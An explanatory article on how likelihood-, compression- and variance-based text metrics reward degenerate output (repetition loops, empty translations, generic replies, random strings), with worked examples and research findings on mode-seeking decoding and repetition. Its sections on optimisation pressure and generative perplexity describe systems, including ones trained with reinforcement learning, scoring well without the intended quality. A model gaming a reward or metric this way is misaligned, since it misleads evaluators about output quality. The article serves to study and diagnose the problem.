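# Degenerate text that scores well: how likelihood, compressibility and variance measures reward repetition, random strings and flat style

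## What likelihood, compressibility and variance measure

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time, which also allows it to write text. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic measures for much of the work of evaluating that writing. Some measures compare an output with a reference text that a person wrote. Others use only the output's probability under some model, how far a file compressor can shrink it, how often its words recur, or how much its predictability varies from word to word. These reference-free measures take little computation, even on millions of outputs, and on ordinary prose they can track qualities that readers want, such as fluency and variety.

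Likelihood, compressibility and variance measures track the qualities they are meant to track less well once a system optimises for them. The system can then produce degenerate text, which is output too repetitive, empty, templated, random or monotonous to be useful to a reader. The kind of degenerate text depends on details of the formula, such as whether it adds or averages log-probabilities.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

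Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use in *Speech and Language Processing*, a decent model gives *blue* or *green* far more probability than *refrigerator*. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

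$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

The same textbook gives an example using a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous one. Its probabilities come from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, California. For "I want English food", the probabilities are 0.25 for *I* at the start of a sentence, 0.33 for *want* after *I*, 0.0011 for *English* after *want*, 0.5 for *food* after *English*, and 0.68 for the sentence ending after *food*. Multiplying them gives the sentence a probability of 0.000031.

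The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

$$u(w_k)=-\log P(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

With natural logarithms the five surprisals are 1.39, 1.11, 6.81, 0.69 and 0.39. They add up to 10.39 and their mean is 2.08. Perplexity is the exponential of that mean, as in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from the company that hosts many open models:

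$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}u(w_k)\right)$$

The perplexity here is about 8.0, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among eight equally likely words. Low perplexity means only that the text is predictable to this particular model. Replacing *English* with *Chinese* doesn't improve the sentence, but it makes it about six times as probable (0.00019) because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often.

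### Adding and averaging log-probabilities

The product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. They can then keep the sum or divide it by the number of tokens, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two texts.

Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.349 and a mean log-probability of -0.105. Appending ninety tokens with probability 0.99 each lowers the joint probability to 0.141 but raises the mean log-probability to -0.020. The longer text therefore scores worse on total log-probability but much better on the mean, whatever the added tokens say, as long as they are easy to predict.

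A sum of log-probabilities favours short text because a log-probability is never positive, so each added token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. This matters most when a program searches for the best-scoring output. Beam search, the standard method in translation, keeps the few best partial sentences at each step. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, notes that a wider beam often increases the bias towards short sentences because the search gets better at finding them. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) used an exact search and found that an empty translation often had the best score of any output.

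Dividing by length is the usual remedy, and it brings a bias of its own. Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-domain Utterances*, gave a speech recogniser that had learned from read-aloud books 39,323 snippets of recorded British conversation, none longer than 15 seconds. They divided each candidate's log-probability by

$$\left(\frac{5+|Y|}{6}\right)^{\alpha}$$

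where $|Y|$ is the candidate's length. At $\alpha=0$ this is the plain sum, and at $\alpha=1$ it is close to a mean. With $\alpha=1$ the recogniser turned 170 snippets into transcripts of at least 200 characters, in which the same words recur over and over. With $\alpha=0$ only 11 of those 170 still came out that long, but the word error rate on the book recordings rose from 4.7% to 6.7%. The size of the drop needs some caution. The team had picked the 170 because they failed at $\alpha=1$, and it counted survivors among them, not new failures elsewhere.

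The padding effect also occurs without loops, as in product recommendation. Some recommenders write out an item's title token by token and can produce only titles in the catalogue. Once the first tokens have narrowed the choice to one item, the rest of a long title is nearly certain, much like the ninety tokens at 0.99. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found that summing log-probabilities favoured items with short texts and that dividing the sum by length favoured items with long ones. They instead measure length by adding up, for each token, the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens permitted at that point, so a forced token adds nothing.

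The mean causes a similar problem when it is used to select training data. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, collected 20 worked solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems and kept the five that were most predictable to a small model. They tried four measures of predictability, and all four favoured solutions with longer steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in many directions, and in a longer step that token has less effect on the mean. An eight-token step beginning "But again" had a mean log-probability of -2.15, while a 67-token step with the same opening had -0.41. Leaving out first tokens when scoring solutions raised the accuracy of models trained on the selected data by about 6% on average over the best earlier method, which supports the view that favouring longer steps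 had made the selection worse.

Averaging log-likelihood also doesn't stop it from favoring bland text. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a dialogue model on film subtitles and ranked its replies by mean log-likelihood. For "what is your name?", the top reply was "I don't know", which scored -0.91, while "My name is Robert" scored -1.55. "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of the sentences in the training data, which is a lot for one phrase, and it fits after almost any question.

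### Entropy, compression and distinct-n

The measures so far need a model's probabilities for the text. Others need only the text, though the word *entropy* covers both kinds and is easy to misread. In general, entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. If $p$ is a model's distribution over the next token, low entropy means the model is confident. If $p(v)$ is the share of a text's tokens that are $v$, the entropy of $p$ is the text's unigram entropy. It depends only on token counts, so shuffling a novel's tokens leaves it unchanged. A generator also has an entropy, taken over all the complete texts it might write. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, stress how much unigram and generator entropy can differ. A system that writes the same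 varied passage every time has high unigram entropy but a generator entropy of zero. Samples of human web text in their comparison had a mean unigram entropy of 5.48 with natural logarithms, about what 240 equally frequent tokens would give.

Compression ratio puts an ordinary file compressor to work. A program such as gzip replaces a string that has already occurred with a short pointer back to it, so repetitive text shrinks more:

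$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

A high compression ratio means the text is redundant, though some papers invert the fraction, so a low ratio means redundancy instead. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends the ratio because it is fast and closely related to slower counts of repeated phrases, but warns that text length distorts it. In the paper's sample of news writing, full articles had a ratio of 2.615 and summaries 2.277, with average lengths of about 452 and 52. Journalists wrote both, and the gap doesn't show that the articles are worse prose. A variant replaces each word with its part-of-speech tag before compressing, which detects repeated sentence patterns even when the words change.

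Distinct-n is the share of a text's n-token sequences that are different from one another:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-token sequences}}{\text{number of all }n\text{-token sequences}}$$

In the dialogue paper that introduced the measure, Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words even for two-word sequences, so published values can differ slightly from those this formula gives. Longer texts tend to score lower because common words inevitably repeat. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) therefore divides the number of different tokens by the number expected in a set of responses of that size.

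### Surprisal variance

The last measure concerns the spread of surprisals. With $\bar u$ for their mean,

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u(w_k)-\bar u\right)^2$$

The variance for "I want English food" is 5.72, and nearly four fifths of it comes from the word *English*. Interest in the measure comes from linguistics, where the uniform information density hypothesis is that speakers spread information evenly to avoid overloading the listener. If so, low variance would be a sign of good communication.

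Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023), in *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, give reason to doubt that generators should aim for even surprisal. They compared human replies with those of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, under several ways of choosing the next token. The human replies were the least even. The most even came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so keeps surprisal low at almost every word. Variance also doesn't depend on the overall level of surprisal, so a text has zero variance whether its tokens are all equally easy or all equally hard to predict.

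### Four short texts under each measure

Four twelve-word texts show how differently these formulas behave:

- an ordinary sentence: "The ferry was late so Marta read the timetable on the wall."
- a loop: "the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat"
- random letters: "xqv kzj wpo tfm rhu bgy cnd lsi eak zvo mhx djq"
- identically built sentences: "The baker sold bread. A farmer grew wheat. One sailor caught fish."

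Some scores require only counting tokens, treating each word or letter group as one token and ignoring capitalization. The loop has 12 tokens but only 3 distinct ones (types), each making up a third of the total. Its unigram entropy is therefore $\log_2 3=1.585$ bits and its distinct-1 is $3/12=0.25$. The random letters and the identically built sentences never repeat a token, so they reach the maximum on both measures. The ordinary sentence scores lower on both because it uses *the* three times.

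The other entries in the table show the direction expected from the definitions, not measured scores. The compression entries are for longer stretches of the same kind of text, because twelve words are too few for gzip to shrink.

| Measure, and what counts as a good score | Ordinary sentence | "the cat sat" four times | Random letters | Identically built sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities, high | loses to a shorter text of the same kind | loses a little with each repeat | very poor | loses to a shorter text of the same kind |
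| Mean log-probability, high (perplexity, low) | middling | good, and better as the loop goes on | very poor | somewhat helped by the pattern |
| Unigram entropy, high | 3.19 bits | 1.585 bits | 3.585 bits | 3.585 bits |
| Distinct-1, high | 0.83 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression ratio, low | middling | very poor | good | middling on words, very poor on parts of speech |
| Surprisal variance, low | often poor | good once the loop is long | depends on the scorer | good if each slot is equally predictable |

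The ordinary sentence doesn't rank first in any row. The loop scores best on likelihood, and noise or a template scores best on the counts of variety. The variance result depends more on the length of the loop and on the scorer. In a short loop, the first "the cat sat" is surprising and the repeats are not, so the surprisals are uneven. After a hundred repeats, almost every token is predictable and the variance is close to zero. If a scorer gave each letter the same probability, even a random string of letters would have zero variance.

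Requiring both low perplexity and high unigram entropy rules out the loop and the random letters. Text made of many different common words in no sensible order can still pass.

### How a measure exerts pressure

A score that measures prose quality poorly does little harm unless some process optimizes text for it. The processes in use differ in how far they can optimize.

Search at decoding time looks for the best-scoring continuation while the model writes. It doesn't change the model, but a thorough search can reach outputs that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, as the empty translations show. Selection among samples has a weaker effect, because a program only picks the best-scoring answer from several that the model wrote by ordinary sampling. The effect grows with the number of samples.

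Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes the model. The model writes an output, a program gives it a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more probable. Over many rounds, an output that was once rare can become the usual one. In their survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) find that the same family of measures is used to judge finished systems, provide rewards, filter training data, and rerank or discard outputs.

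Rankings also influence how research systems are built, even if nobody trains on the score, because researchers keep the settings that improve it. Diffusion language models, for example, refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right, and the exact probability they give to a text generally can't be computed. Their developers mostly report generative perplexity instead, which is the perplexity of a system's own samples under a separate scorer, often GPT-2 Large. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) is typical, and it also reports unigram entropy because repetitive samples can have low perplexity too.

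### Fixed text and chosen text

Ordinary perplexity and generative perplexity apply the same arithmetic to text from different sources. Ordinary evaluation uses human writing set aside before the test, and the model under test supplies only the probabilities. In generative evaluation, the system under test writes the text, or a selection step picks it from the system's outputs, and a separate scorer supplies the probabilities.

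Suppose, for example, that a language has only two words, and each word is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, whatever came before. On a long fixed text, a model with exactly these probabilities has a perplexity of 1.84. A model that puts 0.99 on A has a perplexity of 4.01, because its probabilities must add up to one, which leaves only 0.01 for every B that occurs. The result is different when the accurate model is used to score text that systems generate. A system that writes A and B in the right proportions gets 1.84, while one that writes only A gets 1.43, which is a better score even though the first system imitates the language perfectly.

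Franca and Tong state the general result. Write $P$ for the human text, $R$ for the model that supplies the probabilities and $G$ for the generator. The mean surprisal of a whole text is then

$$\text{fixed text: } H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)\qquad\qquad \text{chosen text: } H(G)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only if they match. On fixed text, $H(P)$ is the same for every model, so a better score can only come from a better match. On chosen text, the generator controls $H(G)$ and can lower it by writing less varied text. The best possible score goes to a generator that always emits the single text the scorer finds most probable.

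Scores on fixed text can also be inflated. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model trained on the test sentences will give them artificially high probability, and that repeated testing can lead developers to tune to the test set unintentionally. Researchers can guard against both problems by keeping the test text separate from training and development. But with chosen text, the weakness is in the formula, so careful testing does not remove it.

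A metric exploit is an output that scores well on a measure without having the quality people wanted the measure to track. It is a special case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether an output is an exploit depends on the task as well as the text. "I don't know" is an exploit when it answers "What is your name?", but it may be the best available reply to a question nobody can answer.

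## Why the most probable text is not typical text

Decoding is the simplest case of chosen text, because the same model supplies the probabilities and writes the output. The single most probable output under a model is called the mode. In open-ended writing, the mode can be very unlike ordinary samples, which a program produces by drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Training fits the whole distribution to human writing, and samples reflect that whole distribution, but the mode is only one point in it. A better search gets closer to the mode, so it can produce text that is less like human writing, even when the model has learned to give human writing high probability.

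### One hundred tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, since heads is the better bet on every toss. Its probability is

$$0.9^{100}\approx 0.000027$$

or about one in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than that. But there are 17.3 trillion such sequences, and together they turn up about 13% of the time:

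$$\binom{100}{10}\times 0.9^{90}\times 0.1^{10}\approx 0.13$$

Someone who looked only at the most probable sequence would conclude that the coin never lands tails.

Information theorists describe the ordinary outcomes with the typical set. It contains the sequences whose mean surprisal is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the entropy $H$ of a single toss:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\log P(x_1,\dots,x_N)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

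With natural logarithms, $H$ is 0.325 for this coin. A sequence with 90 heads has a mean surprisal equal to $H$, while the sequence with 100 heads has a mean surprisal of 0.105. With a margin of 0.11, the typical set consists of the sequences with 85 to 95 heads, and about 94% of runs fall in it. That share approaches 100% as the number of tosses grows, but the all-heads sequence is never in the set.

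Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) introduce the idea with a similar coin in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They warn that the formal theorem doesn't carry over to language models, because a token's probability can depend on everything before it and because texts end. The coin is therefore an analogy, and it shows only that the most probable output is unusual. An unusual output can still be better than the usual ones.

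*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example in which the mode, the most probable text, is better than a typical sample. (Decoding that seeks the mode is usually called MAP, for maximum a posteriori.) A typist copies a collection of good 100-word stories, misspelling each word with probability 0.1. A model that has learned these copies perfectly will produce ten misspellings per sample on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 will have none. Yet the most probable story has no misspellings, since each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Whether the mode of a real model is any good is therefore an empirical question.

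### Human text and beam-search text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared decoding methods using GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They gave the model openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents outside its training data. With each method, they generated 5,000 continuations of at most 200 tokens and measured the probability GPT-2 Large assigned to them. They also counted how many continuations ended in a loop, meaning that a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times at the end.

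| Writer or method | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, $p=0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The beam search text's perplexity of 1.48 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.68 per token, compared with 0.08 for the human text. Beam search produced highly predictable words for whole paragraphs, while people rarely wrote several in a row. After an opening sentence about stranded whales, it kept repeating that their number had increased by more than 50 per cent.

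A more thorough search for probable text would not have led beam search to the human continuations, because they were much less probable per token than the text it had already found. For a prompt about unicorns that speak English, beam search with 32 candidates looped over the name of a Mexican university, and with 64 or more it stopped without producing any text. Beam search looped less often than greedy decoding, and looping declined as the beam widened, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute that decline mainly to the shorter texts that wider beams produced.

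Ordinary samples had higher perplexity than human text, because GPT-2 spreads a little probability over tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens and sampling sometimes picks one. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and the perplexity of its output was much closer to that of human text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later proved that discarding tokens whose probability falls below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has nonzero probability in the true distribution.

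Perplexity can show that text is too predictable, but not that readers dislike it, so Meister and colleagues collected human ratings of stories by a smaller GPT-2 model. For each decoding method, five people rated each of 200 stories for fluency and naturalness. The model's entropy for each prompt was estimated from 100 samples. Stories whose total surprisal was within one standard deviation of that entropy received higher ratings on average than stories outside the range, and the worst-rated stories tended to have much lower surprisal. Fewer than 5% of all texts had surprisal above the range, so the result mainly concerns text that is too predictable. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) reports a similar pattern in human text, where each word's surprisal tends to be close to the entropy of the model's prediction at that point.

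### Empty translations

A striking example of a bad mode comes from translation. For *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne translated 2,169 English news sentences into German and found the most probable translation of each. They could not score every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. But added tokens only lower the total log-probability, so a program can discard a partial translation as soon as its score falls below that of the best complete one found so far.

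Greedy decoding failed to find the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with ten candidates failed for 57.7%. Their outputs still scored 29.3 and 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. The most probable output was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better translation model, it was still empty for 25.8%.

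An output can be the mode and still be very unlikely. Yoshida and colleagues ran the same kind of search on a Chinese-English model. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty output had a log-probability of -7.91, or a probability of 0.00037. The sentence "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" had a log-probability of -9.60, or a probability of 0.000068. Over 99.9% of the probability went to other outputs, and sampling from the model would produce an empty translation about once in 2,700 tries.

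Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how rarely sampling from a translation model produces an empty translation. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for six translation directions. Among sentences similar to the training data, between 7.2% and 29.1% had at least one empty sample, depending on the direction. Those sentences had only about 1.2 empty samples each on average.

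### Generic replies

The same arithmetic explains why searching for the most probable reply produces bland conversation. Suppose that 1% of people answer "How was your weekend?" with "Fine, thanks", and that the rest give one of 10,000 equally common answers about what they did. Each specific answer has a probability of 0.000099, so "Fine, thanks" is about 100 times as probable as any of them. A search for the most probable reply would always return "Fine, thanks", even though 99% of sampled replies would be specific.

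"I don't know" could be the film-subtitle model's most probable output for the same reason. At each new sentence of a longer text, probability is similarly divided among many specific remarks and a few vague ones that fit almost anywhere.

Holtzman and colleagues suspect that this is a property of human language, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, a larger model with the same training objective won't solve the problem. Even a perfect model of human conversation would give any particular informative remark a low probability, because the speaker could have made so many others.

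### When the most probable output is a good one

The mode is a better choice when there are few acceptable outputs. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.999, about 90% of 100-flip runs are all heads, so the most probable sequence is also the usual one. Similarly, a good model can put nearly all its probability on 42 as the answer to 17 + 25. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, choosing the mode is the rule that fits all-or-nothing scoring, in which any output other than the exact target counts as a failure. Such scoring suits a sum, but a translation can differ from the reference in several words and be just as good.

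Grammar correction is a clear example from real text, because the original sentence determines most of the corrected one. *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) cites earlier work that found good modes in models for this task. Yoshida and colleagues saw a similar effect in LLaMA-7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters. The mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the prompts with non-empty modes asked for a fact with a single answer. The share of empty modes fell to 16% in Alpaca and 7.7% in Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on complete responses to users. The prompts that still had empty modes were generally more open-ended.

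In translation, the source sentence fixes the meaning but leaves much of the wording open. The number of acceptable wordings grows quickly with length, so each one tends to become less probable. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation also falls as the source gets longer, but more slowly, which would explain why the most probable translation is more often empty for long sentences.

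Search still improves translations up to a point. In all twelve of Eikema and Aziz's comparisons, beam search scored at least as well as a single random sample on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows BLEU rising until the beam has ten candidates, then falling as the translations become too short.

The most probable output is much better when the search excludes the empty one. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. When the length allowed a full sentence, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant. For the Thai headline, the best output of four tokens was "Four people died", and the best of twelve was the sentence about the tourist zone. Stahlberg and Byrne found a similar effect when they restricted exact search to the length of the human translation. On the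 48.3% of sentences they used for this test, exact search scored 37.9 on BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search. High probability is therefore not a bad sign in itself, at least among short outputs of a sensible length. Neither test covers long open-ended passages, where a repetitive loop can fill any required length.

LLaMA-7B had other bad modes besides empty ones, such as copies of the prompt. Exact search couldn't handle these, so Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to steer beam search towards outputs that a separate model rated highly. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the steered answer 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam-search answer 30.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence about the mode than the searches by length, because the ratings depend on general answer quality as well as on whether an answer is degenerate.

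### Model, data or search

Researchers have blamed bad modes on the training data, the training objective and the decision to look for the mode at all. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a little noise in the data is enough, provided that it takes only a few forms. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally common good translations, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. In a perfectly trained model, each good translation has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output has $\varepsilon/10$. A bad output becomes the mode when

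$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{20},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \varepsilon>\frac{1}{3}$$

A third of the data would have to be bad for the mode to be bad. But if a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, the threshold drops to $7.9\times10^{-30}$. Even a perfect model would then have a bad mode if one example in a trillion were bad, though only one in a trillion of its samples would be bad.

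This shows that noise could cause bad modes without any fault in the model, but it can't explain all of them. Eikema cites an experiment in which translation models gave the empty output a higher probability than the human reference, even though the training data contained no empty translations. Yoshida and colleagues found another counterexample when they trained a GPT-2 model on short, clean stories and had it write final sentences. The model gave the empty ending a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000, which they attribute to model error, probably left over from GPT-2's earlier training.

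Another possible explanation is the way models learn to predict one token at a time. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* summarises several versions of this idea. At each step the probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of stopping rather than continuing must reflect everything that might follow. Models may estimate this poorly and underrate correct translations relative to shorter ones. Eikema suggests more broadly that models must handle contexts they have never seen, and so treat different contexts as if they were alike. For example, if a model treats "She looked at the colorful" and "He painted the old" as similar, it may give *sky* some probability after both. Over a whole text, such errors spread probability across so many outputs that a bad one can end up the most probable. Eikema doesn't test this hypothesis.

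Eikema and Aziz attribute much of the problem to the search instead. They compared samples, beam-search outputs and human references by length, word frequencies and word order. The samples were generally closer to the references, and the beam-search outputs were usually too short. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws on the whole distribution, also worked well. It takes a set of samples and picks the one most similar to the others. With 30 samples, its average METEOR score on the standard test sets was 28.8, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample.

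The diagnoses are largely compatible. A faulty output with a probability of one in 3,000 hardly matters to someone who samples, but exact search will return it if every good output is less probable. Cleaner data or better training can lower the probability of the faulty output, and a different decoding rule can make it harmless. The diagnoses conflict over what a bad mode shows about a model. Stahlberg and Byrne took the empty translations as evidence of a massive failure to represent meaning. The samples are evidence against so broad a conclusion, since a model with an empty mode can still assign most of its probability to reasonable translations.

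### Greedy decoding in current models

Exact search is too slow for practical use, but greedy decoding is widely used, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), which warns that it often leads to repetitive and overly predictable text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for code and factual questions, which fits the argument about tasks with few right answers. Greedy decoding can also miss a highly probable text that starts with a less probable token. This weakness helped in the German translation test, where greedy decoding never returned an empty output.

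Recent work on the weaknesses of greedy decoding is mostly indirect. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) argues that greedy decoding is especially prone to loops because it follows a single path and each repetition makes the next more probable. For *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase each result in turn, for 50 rounds. Greedy decoding soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle, while sampling took longer to start repeating and produced many more different paraphrases. This repetition occurs across successive outputs, so each sentence in the cycle may be perfectly good. In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026), LLaDA-2.1-mini, a model that can fill in tokens in any order, produced the text with its lowest perplexity under GPT-2 Large when decoded greedily. But low perplexity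 is weak evidence of quality here, since the looping text from 2019 also had low perplexity.

How much greedy decoding harms open-ended writing by the strongest current models remains unclear. The lower rates of empty modes in Alpaca and Guanaco suggest that training on complete responses reduces the problem, but both are small models from 2023, and an exact search of a much larger model would take far more computation.

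## Why models fall into repetition loops

Greedy decoding often ends in a loop because every token a model writes becomes part of the context for the next one, and a phrase already in the context usually becomes more probable. The arithmetic of the mode doesn't explain why loops are so common, since a bad mode can take many forms, including an empty answer or a copy of the prompt.

### How each repeat makes the next one likelier

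Suppose a model has just written "The lake is calm.", which is five tokens counting the full stop. If the next sentence also begins "The lake is", the context now contains an example of how that phrase continues, so *calm* gets a higher probability than it did the first time. Greedy decoding picks it again, the context then contains two examples, and the probability of *calm* rises further. The numbers in this table are invented, and all five tokens have the same probability to keep the arithmetic simple.

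| Copies already in the context | Probability of each token | Chance that sampling repeats the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 90% |

A program that samples would repeat the full sentence 5% of the time after one copy and 90% of the time after four. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, whether its probability is 0.30 or 0.98, so it doesn't have the early chances to escape that sampling has. Each further copy also lowers the perplexity of the whole text, as adding any easily predicted tokens would.

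In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement by giving a model repetitive text they had constructed. They trained the model, which had 750 million parameters (about the size of GPT-2 Large), on Wikipedia articles. Then they took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times and fed the result to the model. For every copy, they recorded the average probability of its tokens, the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first copy, and the share that were both more probable and the model's top choice.

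When a sentence had already appeared once, over 90% of its tokens became more probable, on average. This held for all three kinds of text, including the random strings. All three measures kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Sentences that were probable to begin with rose faster and higher, which makes greedy decoding prone to repetition loops, since it tends to produce such sentences. People seldom repeat a sentence back to back, and such repeats made up only 0.02% of the Wikipedia text. The model is old and small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones.

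Because the researchers supplied the repeats, their experiment shows why a loop continues but not how it starts. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) examines how loops start. It mainly concerns pruned models, from which developers have removed parts to save computation, but one test used an unpruned model. In that test, the team generated 1,000 sequences, found where the dominant phrase in each loop first began to recur, and corrected two tokens there. This could disrupt the loop, which suggests that many loops depend on a few choices near the beginning.

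### The training objective

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blame repetition on the likelihood objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the next token of human text. They trained a similar Wikipedia model and had it continue human openings with greedy decoding. On average, 43% of the n-token sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. When the model only had to predict the next word of human text, its top prediction was one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was one of them 49% of the time. These results also come from an older model.

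The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the gap between 62% and 49% would remain even if the model's probabilities were perfect. Even an accurate model's top predictions contain too many common outcomes, just as the most likely sequence for the biased coin is all heads. In text, those outcomes are common words, which are likely to have occurred recently.

Welleck and colleagues see two flaws in the training objective. First, it fits the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks first, although greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token. Second, it trains the model to predict one token at a time in human text, so the model is never trained to continue its own text, where one error can lead to others. As a test, they added a term to the objective that lowers the probability of tokens already in the context, and the model repeated itself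 much less. This doesn't confirm that the two flaws cause repetition, because a penalty on repetition could reduce it whatever its cause.

### Repetition in the training data

People repeat words for good reasons, and a model trained on their writing may learn to repeat too much. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested this idea on five datasets. They split each dataset into six parts by how repetitive the texts were and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

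A second experiment used whole datasets and is more informative, because repetitive texts may also differ from others in subject and form. During training, the researchers gave each repeated phrase a 60% chance of being hidden from the model's attention, the part of the network that takes information from earlier tokens. The model had to predict the next words without the hidden phrases. For comparison, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens hidden. The table gives the results on Wikipedia text. Its middle column is one minus distinct-4, as a percentage.

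| Training | Repeated four-token sequences in greedy output | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.64% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 22.66% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 2.14% | 28.26 |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.28% | |

Hiding repeated phrases nearly eliminated the repetition and had a large effect on legal and web text too. But it made the model worse at predicting human writing, because earlier occurrences of a phrase are useful evidence about what comes next. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs and found that about half were grammatical and about a quarter concerned the text's topic. Hiding the earlier occurrence noticeably lowered the model's probabilities only for the topic words. An article about generals keeps mentioning generals, so a model that learns to copy such words will predict the article better.

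These results are evidence against blaming the likelihood objective alone, since the model that rarely looped had the same objective as the one that often did. Li and colleagues also argue that other remedies work because they, too, penalise repetition in the training data. One such remedy weakens the training signal for every word that has already occurred in the context, and it cut repeated four-token sequences from 32.64% to 4.44%. Applying it only to words in repeated phrases gave 6.94%, while applying it to an equal number of random context words gave 10.94%. Targeting repeated phrases worked better, but targeting random words still achieved most of the reduction, so the experiment only partly supports their claim.

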